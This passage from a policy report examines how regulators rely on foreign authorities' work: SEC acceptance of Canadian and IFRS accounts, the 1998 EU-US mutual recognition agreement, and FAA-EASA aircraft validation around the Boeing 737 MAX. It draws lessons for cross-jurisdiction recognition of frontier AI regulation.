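The adjustments could be very large. When Daimler-Benz listed in New York in 1993, it reported a profit of DM 615 million for the year under German rules and a loss of about DM 1.8 billion under American ones. Neither figure was fraudulent. German rules, unlike American ones, let a company build up hidden reserves in good years and release them in bad ones.

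Breeden said there was little question about the quality of Canadian accounting, but he was concerned about comparability. Someone choosing between shares in a Canadian company and an American one is likely to compare their earnings, which is hard if the companies measure earnings differently. Comparability matters less to a buyer of safe bonds, because the company will probably repay regardless of how it measures earnings, and the SEC waived reconciliation for investment-grade debt.

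His distinction is useful outside accounting too. A document can contain everything readers need to know about one company and still be of little use for comparing it with another. A regulator's decision to accept the document unchanged should depend on whether its readers want to understand one company or compare several.

Breeden intended to propose that the reconciliation requirement lapse after two years, once the SEC had a better idea of its costs and benefits. It did not lapse, and the SEC's manual still lists it among the contents of Form F-10. Most Canadian companies eventually stopped having to reconcile their accounts because Canada moved its public companies to international accounting standards from 2011, and by then the SEC no longer required reconciliation from foreign companies using those standards.

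### Accepting a standard that neither side owns

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body based in London, issues International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). In 2002 the IASB and its American counterpart agreed to work towards removing the differences between their rules. From 2005 the EU required its listed companies to use IFRS in their consolidated accounts, so the SEC began receiving many accounts prepared under the same foreign standards. That year the SEC's chief accountant published a "roadmap" for ending reconciliation by 2009, and staff studied how companies were applying IFRS.

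In November 2007, ahead of the roadmap's deadline, the SEC decided to let foreign private issuers file IFRS accounts without reconciling them to US GAAP (final rule, *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements*, 2008). The two sets of rules still differed. For instance, American companies could value their inventory on the assumption that they sell the newest goods first, which IFRS forbids. The SEC accepted the remaining differences because the convergence work had already reduced them and had shown that the two boards could manage the rest.

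The rule covers only IFRS "as issued by the IASB", which excluded the EU's version. The EU had carved out part of IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments, giving companies more flexibility in accounting for hedges (trades meant to offset another risk). According to Mondaq's *Countdown to the Elimination of US GAAP Reconciliation Requirements*, existing filers that had used the carve-out got a two-year transition, during which they could reconcile their accounts to the IASB's version instead of to US GAAP. Accounts that follow any other variant count as home-country accounts, and the company must reconcile them to US GAAP in full.

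Although the European change affected few companies, accepting it would have made it hard for the SEC to refuse other local variants. The SEC would then have had to compare each country's version with American rules and keep track of amendments. By insisting on the original text, it could make a single comparison that covered every country using IFRS. This also gave governments a reason not to change the standards, because any departure would burden their own companies.

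The EU reciprocated in December 2008, when the European Commission declared US GAAP equivalent to IFRS. Without that decision, a rule would have required many foreign companies listed in Europe to restate their accounts from January 2009. Although the two decisions had the same effect, the EU accepted an American national standard, while the SEC accepted an international one and declined to recognise the EU's version of it.

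### What investors lost when reconciliation ended

Critics of the decision feared that investors would lose information they used, and there was some evidence for this. The accounting researchers Lucy Huajing Chen and Heibatollah Sami studied companies that reconciled their earnings from international standards to US GAAP. They found in 2008 that trading around the filing was heavier when the difference between the two earnings figures was larger, which suggests that at least some investors were reading the reconciliation and learning from it.

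A 2012 study by Yongtae Kim, Haidan Li and Siqi Li of Santa Clara University offers a better test of whether the reconciliation was useful, because it examined foreign companies listed in the United States after they stopped reconciling their accounts to US standards. If investors had lost valuable information, the shares should have become harder to trade, and people with private information should have gained an advantage over other investors. The researchers found no evidence of either. They also found no effect on the companies' cost of equity or on analysts' forecasts, and the companies had not increased their other disclosures to make up for the loss.

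These findings are compatible. Investors may react to a reconciliation when they have one and still manage without it, particularly once analysts have learned to read IFRS accounts directly. The later result is reassuring about the SEC's decision, but the change coincided with the financial crisis, which disrupted trading everywhere and would make a small effect hard to detect. The SEC had also spent years preparing to accept IFRS, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a regulator dropped a reconciliation requirement between two systems that nobody had tried to bring together.

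### When acceptance depends on the standard-setter

By accepting IFRS in 2007, the SEC came to rely on the IASB, a body it does not control, and it had made the board's funding part of the case for doing so. Thomson Reuters' *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies’ Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins, speaking in Paris on September 10, 2025, warned that if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", a premise of the 2007 decision might no longer hold and the SEC might have to review the decision.

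Atkins complained about more than funding. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the IASB, now also runs a board that writes sustainability standards, and the Trump administration has been removing environmental and social policies from American regulation. Romanek's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* quotes him as saying that accounting standards must not become "a backdoor to achieve political or social agendas". He urged the foundation to put the accounting board first.

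The worry about money has some basis. *IFRS Foundation update*, a September 2025 presentation by the foundation's managing director, Michel Madelain, lists "erosion or uncertainties on funding model" among the foundation's weaknesses, along with its standards being a free good. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* reports that the foundation replied to Atkins that it was halfway through a two-year programme to develop a long-term funding strategy.

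If the SEC withdrew acceptance, companies such as Shell and Rio Tinto would have to produce figures under American accounting rules again after nearly two decades without them, and some might leave American exchanges instead. That makes a full reversal unlikely, but the threat is still useful to the SEC. Atkins used it to press the organisation behind IFRS over its priorities, without arguing that IFRS accounts had become less reliable.

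### Why Canada remained the only partner

Breeden had hoped that the MJDS would be a first step. The SEC's 2008 talks on mutual recognition included the European Commission, Canada and Australia, but no other country has obtained an equivalent of the Canadian system for company disclosures. The main disadvantage, which the SEC names in its 2025 release, is the time it takes to assess countries one by one. Few countries would justify that effort as well as Canada did, because so many Canadian companies were already in the American market.

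Other reforms probably also weakened the case for extending a system like Canada's to other countries. In 1999 the SEC rewrote Form 20-F, the annual report that most other foreign private issuers use, to follow disclosure standards endorsed by IOSCO. A company could then prepare much of the same material for several countries without those countries having to recognise each other's rules. Once the SEC had also accepted IFRS, European companies had less to gain from such a system. However, the SEC has used recognition for narrower documents. Its 2020 rule on payments by oil, gas and mining companies to governments lets a company file a report it prepared for a comparable foreign regime.

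Companies on Form 20-F get looser deference. They file an American form but have up to four months after the financial year ends to do so, while domestic companies have 60 to 90 days. They need not file quarterly reports, and their reports of important events on Form 6-K cover only what they publish elsewhere. The SEC granted these concessions on the understanding that most such companies would face meaningful disclosure rules at home and that their shares would trade there. Unlike with Canada, it made no finding about each country.

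The SEC's 2025 release shows that this understanding is badly out of date. For the 2023 financial year, 967 companies filed annual reports on Form 20-F and 146 Canadian companies filed on Form 40-F. Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime* recounts that in 2003 the most common home jurisdictions on Form 20-F were Canada and the United Kingdom. Twenty years later the most common place of incorporation was the Cayman Islands and the most common headquarters was mainland China. About 55% of the companies had their shares traded almost entirely in the United States. These companies were mostly small, so their share of the group's total market value is much lower than 55%.

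Some home regulators had meanwhile been deferring to the SEC. Israel, for example, lets certain companies report under the law of the place where they have their primary listing instead of under its own rules. Each regulator can defend its choice separately, but together they can leave a company with only the reduced American duties. A frontier AI developer could end up in the same position if the EU excused it from European requirements because of its Californian documents, and California accepted its European documents.

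The SEC asked for comments on six ways to narrow the definition of a foreign private issuer. The simplest would require a minimum share of trading abroad. Even a 1% minimum would disqualify 519 of the 943 companies in the SEC's sample, and a 50% minimum would disqualify 716. A second option would admit only companies from jurisdictions whose rules and oversight the SEC judged robust, and only if the companies were subject to those rules "without modification or exemption". This would directly address the Israeli problem. The SEC also asked whether the MJDS would be a good model for recognition agreements with more countries. The other three options were to tighten the existing tests of American ownership and business contacts, to require a listing on a major foreign exchange, and to require that the home regulator have joined IOSCO's agreement on enforcement cooperation.

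The SEC acknowledged that judging whole foreign regimes would be difficult. Its staff have limited expertise in foreign law and would depend on the cooperation of foreign authorities. They would also have to monitor those regimes for changes, and withdrawing an approval could be highly disruptive for companies that relied on it.

In 2026 the SEC left foreign private issuers largely out of a package of reforms that would ease disclosure for domestic companies, saying it wanted to finish this review first. It was targeting October for a proposal on foreign private issuers, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses SEC’s 2026 Rulemaking Agenda* (2026). Meanwhile, Congress's Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act took effect on March 18, 2026, as JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) notes. The rules implementing the act require directors and officers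 of foreign private issuers with registered shares to disclose their holdings and trades. FindKnowDo's *SEC Requires Ownership and Trading Disclosure from Foreign Private Issuers* says this duty has long applied to domestic companies.

The SEC excluded the MJDS from its review because it had compared Canadian and American regulation before adopting the system and had monitored the system since. But Canadian companies must be foreign private issuers to use the MJDS, so a narrower definition of that term could still shut some of them out. Davies' *Concept Release* (2025), a Canadian law firm bulletin, calls this "collateral damage".

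## Accepting foreign tests and inspections: the 1998 EU–US mutual recognition agreement

In 1998 the EU, then formally the European Community, and the United States agreed that for six kinds of product, a body in the exporting country could carry out the tests or inspections that the importing country required. This is narrower than the SEC's policy of letting a Canadian company sell shares with a prospectus written to Canadian rules, because a European telephone on sale in America still has to meet American rules. The EU's Official Journal (1999) records that the two sides signed the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) in London on May 18, 1998, and that it took effect on December 1.

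### Testing at home against foreign rules

Suppose a German company wants to sell cordless telephones in the United States, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio equipment. Under the agreement, a German authority designates a laboratory that can test against the FCC's rules. The EU proposes the laboratory to a Joint Committee, in which each side has one vote. The United States has 60 days to confirm the laboratory or contest its competence with documented evidence. Once the committee lists the laboratory, the FCC must accept its results without further testing. Telephones that exceed an FCC limit fail, even if they would pass in Germany.

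Under Article 4, the agreement does not commit either side to accept the other's standards, or to treat them as equivalent, unless an annex provides for it. Most of the annexes therefore cover less than the name "mutual recognition agreement" suggests. As Nicolaidis and Shaffer explain, the term first described contracts between private testing bodies within Europe, and governments later adopted it.

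If the AI Office accepted an American evaluator's tests on these terms, the developer would still have every duty under the AI Act. (Article 39 of the Act provides for foreign assessment bodies, but only for high-risk systems.)

The importing country keeps considerable control. It can still recall or ban a product it finds unsafe or non-compliant, as long as it gives the other side its reasons within 15 days. It can also challenge a listed laboratory and insist on its suspension if the committees, which have ten days each, do not settle the matter. Results from before the suspension normally remain valid. A regulator can therefore stop relying on one laboratory without rejecting the other country's whole system. Both sides must give 60 days' notice of relevant changes in their law, and either can end a single annex or the whole agreement on six months' notice.

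### Radio equipment and electrical safety

Two annexes, on telecommunications equipment and on electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device disturbs other equipment), still operate. The EU-US Joint Committee added another testing body under the second in *Decision No 55/2017 of the Joint Committee* (2018). On the American side, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department institute that houses CAISI, selects among the bodies that want to assess products for Europe. Under the procedure described in NIST's *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements*, a body is accredited to an international standard by one of two American accreditors and applies to NIST, which nominates it to the European Commission and monitors it afterwards.

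These annexes have survived several changes in European law. When the EU replaced its compatibility directive in 2016, every American body's approval under the old directive lapsed, but NIST had started taking applications under the new one five months earlier. In September 2025, NIST updated its checklist for judging whether a body can assess radio equipment against the EU's cybersecurity requirements, which did not exist in 1998. A similar arrangement for AI evaluators could keep up with revisions to the EU's Code of Practice if the evaluators requalified each time.

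The electrical safety annex failed over who would control the laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, requires a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" to approve most electrical equipment used at work. The annex was supposed to let European laboratories obtain this status. A European authority would visit the laboratory, assess it under OSHA's procedures and send OSHA a complete file. OSHA agreed to rely on the visit but kept the right to consent or object under American law, normally within 120 business days instead of the agreement's usual 60 days.

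The negotiators had also tied the telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility annexes to this one. Those two could move from a two-year trial phase to full operation only when a "representative number" of laboratories had won acceptance for electrical safety. OSHA's decisions therefore affected two sectors it did not regulate. Linking sectors can be a sensible bargaining tactic, because it stops one side from taking the annexes it likes and neglecting the rest, but it also lets the most reluctant agency delay the others.

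In 2007 the European Commission tried a different approach and asked OSHA to accept a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer itself states that a product meets the standard. The EU already allowed this for the same products. Manufacturers there keep a technical file showing how they tested the product, and authorities check goods already on sale.

In December 2010, OSHA refused to accept manufacturers' self-declarations of conformity. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) explains that its governing statute requires a high degree of protection for workers, and that nobody had supplied valid statistics showing that self-declaration achieved it. OSHA also believed it lacked the legal authority and resources to recall, ban or confiscate products, which a regulator needs if it lets manufacturers vouch for their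 own products. It added that it was not calling the European system deficient for Europe.

A lenient check before sale can work well if the authorities have strong powers afterwards. A host country that adopts the lenient check without those powers gets less protection than the home country does. Illinois would have a similar problem if it accepted a developer's self-written European Model Report in place of the annual independent audit.

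European manufacturers still want US recognition for European testing bodies, which the 1998 annex was meant to provide. In May 2023 the industry association Orgalim (2023) asked for an agreement allowing these bodies to become recognised laboratories for machinery and related electrical equipment. At the time, OSHA required a recognised laboratory's mark on 37 categories of product.

### Medical devices

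The medical devices annex required more of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). European assessment bodies, often private firms that manufacturers hire, would review devices against FDA requirements and send their reports to the FDA, which would normally endorse them. The annex started with simple products, such as hearing aids, dental handpieces and oxygen tents, and excluded the riskiest class of device.

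A three-year transition came first, with seminars, joint training and inspections that the other side could observe. A European body then had to prove itself by submitting "a sufficient number of adequate reports". The annex stalled at this stage and never came into operation. One difficulty was probably that a body needed customers to build a record, but manufacturers had little reason to pay an unproven reviewer whose work the FDA might repeat. The FDA was also new to using outside reviewers and was still piloting their use to assess devices for the American market.

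A new AI evaluator could face the same circular problem. A regulator could avoid it by commissioning some evaluations itself during the trial period, or by repeating a few of the foreign body's tests and comparing the results.

### Drug factories, 1998 to 2019

Drug regulators inspect factories for "good manufacturing practice", which includes production methods, facilities and controls. Irish inspectors and then FDA inspectors could check much the same things at a plant in Ireland that supplied both the EU and the US. The agreement's drug annex was meant to let the importing authority use the exporting authority's report.

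The annex defined two regulatory systems as equivalent if they were comparable enough for their inspections to give adequate information about compliance, even if their procedures differed. Each authority had to show "a demonstrated pattern of consistent performance", and the two sides allowed three years to establish this through exchanges of reports, joint training and joint inspections. After that, the annex went unused for well over a decade. In *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*, published by American Pharmaceutical Review, the FDA describes the eventual agreement as two decades in the making.

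In 2012 Congress gave the FDA express authority to rely on foreign inspections if it found the foreign authority capable of meeting American requirements, and the assessments resumed in 2014. The FDA drew on an existing joint programme in which EU countries audited each other's inspectorates, sending staff to observe the audits. They could see how an inspectorate worked and how critically its European peers judged it. Meanwhile a European team assessed the FDA. The British regulator agreed in 2015 to lead that team, according to the trade notice *MRA: FDA now recognizes EU Inspectorates in 8 of 28 countries*.

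The two sides amended the annex in 2017. The EU recognised the FDA that June, and in August the FDA signed a commitment that let it share commercially confidential information with the Commission and the European Medicines Agency. The amended annex came into force on November 1, with the FDA recognising eight national inspectorates. According to the notice, the list reflected the order in which the FDA had done its assessments and should not be read as a ranking.

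The FDA then recognised member states country by country. It had recognised 26 by June 11, 2019, with Germany and Slovakia still to come, according to *US-EU Mutual Recognition Pact Adds Luxembourg, Netherlands* (Mezher, 2019). It recognised Germany on June 26 and Slovakia on July 11, four days before the deadline. The FDA took five years to assess all 28, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

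The annex expanded to cover veterinary medicines on May 30, 2023, when the EU recognised the FDA's veterinary inspections and the FDA recognised those of 16 member states (European Medicines Agency, 2026). FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* now lists 18 member states for veterinary drugs and all 27 for human drugs. The FDA also has mutual recognition agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

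According to official guidance quoted in *No more FDA Inspections in the EU*, each side keeps "the right to inspect in each other's territory at any time", and the FDA is only expected not to duplicate a recognised authority's inspection. The FDA also still makes its own decisions. Abdoo (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, describes regulators relying on each other's "factual findings". If an Italian inspector reports a contaminated production line, the FDA can accept that finding and decide for itself what to do about American supplies.

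The savings depend on how many trips inspectors avoid, so they are far larger for some countries than others. Between 2009 and 2018 the FDA made most of its European inspections in Germany, Italy, France, the United Kingdom and Spain. The first eight inspectorates the FDA recognised included all of these except Germany's, so it could start cutting inspections in four of the five countries before it had recognised every member state.

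The AI Office could proceed in the same way with the American states, beginning with whichever state authority had shown that it could check a developer's claims and adding others later. It would not need to decide whether the United States as a whole has an adequate regime for frontier AI. It could also accept an American authority's findings about what happened in a test while judging for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

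### Why some annexes worked

American trade officials could get regulators to negotiate, but they could not change the regulators' statutes or budgets. OSHA and the FDA had domestic mandates and were fairly independent, and Congress had not funded them to help exporters. Recognition was easier for the FCC because it already relied on outside accreditation and lets private bodies certify equipment. OSHA also uses private laboratories, but it reviews each applicant on site and audits the laboratories every year, so relying on a European authority's judgment meant giving up more oversight than it did for the FCC.

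Differences in capacity among the member states' inspectorates slowed the work. The FDA had to assess each inspectorate separately, and the number of member states rose from 15 in 1998 to 28 in 2013. By comparison, the EU's AI Office would have to assess only three American states.

Common standards helped as well. In 2004 the two sides made a separate agreement on marine equipment that went further than the 1998 one by providing for technical regulations to be treated as equivalent. Both sides were committed to the work of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, so much of the substance had already been negotiated there. Their rules for radio testing had less in common, but both sides used the same international guides to decide whether a laboratory was competent.

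Accepting foreign tests would be harder for frontier AI than for telephones. A laboratory can measure a telephone's emissions against a number in the FCC's rules, but SB 53 leaves much of the method for assessing catastrophic risk to the developer. A European evaluator asked to test a model against Californian requirements would therefore have no fixed procedure to use. It could check whether the developer had followed its own framework, but that is closer to an audit than a product test.

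Another possible explanation for the failures, which fits electrical safety fairly well, is that too little trade was at stake for anyone to push to make the agreement work. American manufacturers could already sell most electrical products in Europe on their own declaration, and the annex gave American laboratories' reports a role only if a European authority challenged a product. The benefits went mainly to European exporters, while an American agency had to do the work. OSHA said in 2010 that it had received no convincing evidence that its laboratory rules were a barrier to trade.

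The drug annex lay unused for years even though drugs are among the most valuable goods that the EU and the US sell each other, so commercial interest was evidently not enough. By 2017 the FDA had its own reason to want an agreement, because it could move inspectors from European factories to riskier ones elsewhere. Center for Biosimilars quotes the agency on "refocusing our resources on inspections in higher risk countries". Regulators seem to cooperate more readily when recognition reduces their work, and a small AI office with many models to examine might have the same motive.

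### Transatlantic recognition since 2019

The Commission has tried to extend the 1998 approach to more products. It proposed a new agreement on conformity assessment in October 2019, according to the German electrical industry association ZVEI (2023). European Boating Industry's *European Commission publishes proposal for conformity assessment agreement with US* lists machinery, gas appliances, protective equipment, fireworks and recreational boats among the products. Recreational boats already had an annex in the 1998 agreement. Orgalim was still campaigning for the machinery part of the proposal more than three years later.

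In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU and US said they intended to accept each other's car standards. This would go beyond accepting tests to recognizing the rules themselves, which the 1998 agreement had avoided. A car built to American safety standards could be sold in Europe even where European standards differ.

The two systems also check cars differently. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator tests some afterwards and can order recalls. In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. Full acceptance would therefore require Europe to trust the American method of checking as well as the American rules. OSHA faced an equivalent choice about the European method in 2010 and declined to accept it.

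In June 2026 the EU's member governments, meeting in the Council, formally adopted two regulations to carry out the statement's tariff commitments, as EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) reports. The regulations change the tariffs importers pay, but not the safety standards a car must meet.

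## Relying on another authority's aircraft certificates before and after the Boeing 737 MAX

Before an airliner can carry passengers, an aviation authority must certify that its design meets the safety rules. Boeing gets this "type certificate" from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Airbus gets it from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), but each company also needs the other authority's approval to sell across the Atlantic. The second authority mostly relies on the first one's work. This requires more trust than accepting a laboratory's measurements of a telephone, because the second authority is relying on another government's judgement about a very complicated machine. The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in five months, is a well-documented case of a home regulator not examining a design closely enough.

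### One authority certifies, the other validates

The EU and the United States signed their aviation safety agreement on June 30, 2008, and it took effect on May 1, 2011, according to European Sources Online. The FAA certifies designs from American applicants, EASA certifies those from European ones, and the other authority then "validates" the certificate. Under Article 4 of the FAA's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, each side must accept the other's findings and approvals on the terms in the annexes, but neither generally accepts the other's standards. So the FAA must also confirm that a Boeing design meets the European requirements.

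Procedures that the two authorities revise every few years set how much the second authority may re-examine. Revision 7 of EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures* provides three routes. For minor design changes and most repairs, the second authority issues no approval of its own and only audits a sample each year. For some larger changes that raise no new questions, it issues a certificate within 15 working days without technical review. It examines the design only on the third route, called technical validation.

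New types of airliner take the third route. So do major changes to an existing type if they involve new technology, a new use of old technology, an exemption from the rules, or anything on the second authority's list of safety concerns. EASA's list for large aeroplanes includes multicore processors.

Even on this route, once the second authority has familiarised itself with the design, it can study only the features that triggered the review. If it plans to go further, the first authority is supposed to object. The first authority also decides which route a project takes. If the second disagrees, it can raise the matter later but must meanwhile process the application as classified. The second authority's scrutiny therefore depends heavily on the first noticing and reporting what is new.

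These rules came after the MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017 under a 2015 revision. But the authorities were already moving towards re-examining each other's approvals less. In September 2017 they signed Revision 6, which allowed them to accept more approvals without technical involvement, according to AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017).

The agreement also lets either side stop relying on the other. Under Article 15, each can choose its own level of protection and take immediate measures against a danger, provided it informs the other within 15 days. If they disagree about certain findings and consultations fail, either can suspend acceptance of those findings on 30 days' notice. Ending the whole agreement takes 60 days. In both cases, approvals an authority has already given remain valid.

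### Boeing employees working for the FAA

No authority has enough engineers to check every calculation behind an airliner, so most appoint people inside the manufacturer to do some of the checking. Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 of its own employees for this, and some of them could act on the FAA's behalf to approve documents and find that a design complied with the rules.

After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the FAA office supervising Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing programme. The panel thought the office might have had too few experienced people to oversee delegation, though it did not object to delegation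 itself.

At first the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX. As the project went on, the FAA handed over more, including safety documents it had originally kept for itself on the flight-control software later implicated in the crashes. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the engineers who did this work. They were expected to try to settle questions inside the unit before involving the FAA's experts.

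The transatlantic agreement extended this arrangement to Europe. Each side recognised the other's existing system of delegation as equivalent to its own, and agreed to give findings by a manufacturer's employees the same validity as findings by the authority. Only delegation systems introduced after the agreement took effect had to go through "confidence building measures" first. Boeing's unit was apparently exempt, because the FAA had been overseeing it since 2009. EASA could therefore accept a Boeing employee's finding as the FAA's. A regulator that accepted an American state's findings about an AI model would also need to check who had made them, since developers do much of their own assessment.

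### What regulators knew about MCAS

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise in some conditions. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing designed it for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after test flights showed that the plane handled unacceptably near a stall.

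MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. In its own review, the FAA (2021) put the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues.

Boeing did not update its certification plans, or some of its safety documents, to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. Some FAA staff may have been briefed, but the agency's technical experts could not have learned from the documents how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how much it could do. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA board that set training requirements was not fully aware of what MCAS did.

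In a September 2020 report, the House transportation committee's majority staff found evidence that some of this was deliberate. Boeing employees had discussed in 2013 how describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assumptions gave pilots four seconds to react to a runaway stabiliser. The staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

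Foreign authorities saw even less, because their information about the design came largely from Boeing and the FAA. During its validation, EASA recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft, but Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX wrote to an FAA official that he would be travelling and "jedi-mind tricking regulators" into accepting the training the FAA had accepted. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. Brazil's regulator did list MCAS among the differences that pilots should learn about, so a validating authority could find out that the system existed, but could do so without learning that one faulty sensor could activate it.

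The panel thought that the FAA's technical staff should have been told plainly about MCAS because it was novel. Under Revision 7, novelty would also trigger a closer look by EASA. But under the same procedures, existing technology is not automatically novel when a manufacturer first uses it on another product line. Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on a military tanker, so a company could still argue that such a function was not new. EASA has tried to depend less on whether a function counts as novel by adding system safety requirements to its list of concerns.

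The panel also raised a more basic problem. A complex aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe, because the rules don't anticipate every way its systems might interact. A host may therefore accept an accurate finding of compliance for an unsafe aircraft. This is a serious worry for AI disclosures, since a developer can publish everything California requires about a model that turns out to be dangerous.

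### Two crashes, two groundings and two returns

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself, and EASA adopted the order. In December the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

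Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day. On March 12 EASA grounded it in Europe and barred foreign airlines from flying it there. That evening the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding, and that no other authority had given it data that would justify one. The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, citing new evidence.

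EASA grounded the 737 MAX within two days of the Ethiopian Airlines crash, while the FAA still allowed it to fly. EASA did not need US consent, because Article 15 of the EU-US aviation safety agreement preserved its power to act on safety grounds.

In April 2019 EASA told the FAA its conditions for letting the MAX return to service. EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself, delegating none of that work to the FAA, and would do its own broader review. It also wanted a sufficient understanding of both accidents and proper crew training. In September 2020 EASA pilots flew the modified aircraft from Vancouver.

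The FAA lifted its grounding on November 18, 2020, and EASA followed 70 days later, on January 27, 2021. Both approved the same basic repair, in which MCAS compares two sensors and no longer repeats its command. EASA also allowed pilots to disable a distracting false stall warning and temporarily barred them from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to work on a further independent source of sensor data.

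The extra ten weeks probably cost European airlines little, because the pandemic had left them with far more aircraft than they needed. In a normal winter, they would have pressed EASA much harder to accept the FAA's decision.

### Tighter certification and its costs

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Manufacturers can face penalties for concealing these features. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who works on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with that work. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind a critical feature before delegating findings about it.

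Most of these measures improve the home regulator's supervision, but they also help foreign authorities, because EASA can learn from the FAA only what the FAA knows.

EASA also began to examine Boeing's later aircraft more closely. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, describes European validation as moving towards very low involvement before the crashes, then becoming more involved again. It reports closer attention to flight controls, avionics and human factors on the 777X, Boeing's next large airliner. Boeing's statements fit this account. In January 2021 it postponed the first delivery of the 777X to late 2023 and took a $6.5 billion accounting charge, partly because of a new assessment of what regulators around the world would require. After discussions with regulators, it also planned changes to the electronics that control the aircraft's moving surfaces.

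In October 2025 Boeing again postponed the first delivery, originally planned for 2020, to 2027 and took a further charge of $4.9 billion. The pandemic, technical faults and the FAA's own caution all contributed to the delays, and Boeing has not published a breakdown, so its charges do not measure the cost of European scrutiny. They show how expensive a delay in certification can become, and therefore why manufacturers want the second authority to do as little as possible.

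EASA still relies on the FAA for much else. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, EASA adopted the FAA's emergency grounding order within a day.

### Faster validation, and a threat against Canada

By 2025 the authorities were again trying to speed up validation. An amended version of Revision 7 took effect on June 10, 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page. That same month, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint plan to align how they certify and validate electric air taxis.

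The American government was then much more forceful with Canada. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, had not validated four business jets made by Gulfstream, an American company. The FAA had certified the oldest of them, the G500, in 2018. On January 29, 2026, President Trump announced on social media that the United States was "hereby decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. He also threatened a 50% tariff. According to ch-aviation, a White House official later said decertification would affect only new aircraft.

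Trump did not explain how he would do this. Certification is the FAA's job, and under existing regulations the agency can apparently revoke a certificate only for safety reasons. A month earlier, it had certified Bombardier's newest jet, the Global 8000. But FAA administrator Bryan Bedford supported the complaint. In Bloomberg Government's *FAA Backs Trump's Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026), he questioned whether other authorities devoted as many resources to American products as the FAA did to theirs. The FAA said it expected other authorities to accept its certifications.

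That is stronger than the usual understanding. Lampert and Shepardson (2026) explain in *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat* that other countries typically validate the primary regulator's decision but have the right to refuse or ask for more data.

Canada's transport minister said he did not interfere in certification, though he had been in touch with the manufacturers. Morrison (2026) reported that Transport Canada certified the G500 and G600 on February 15. It certified the G700 and G800 on February 23, less than four weeks after the threat. The FAA never carried out the threatened decertification.

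Canada may already have been close to finishing its review, but its approval of the two newer jets is hard to separate from the threat. The FAA had certified them conditionally, giving Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to prove that they worked properly when ice might form in the fuel system. Newsday (2026) noted that Canada approved them while that question was still open. EASA had also approved the G700, within about two months of the FAA, so Canada's decision was not reckless. But other regulators now have reason to wonder whether a Canadian validation reflects Canada's own judgement.

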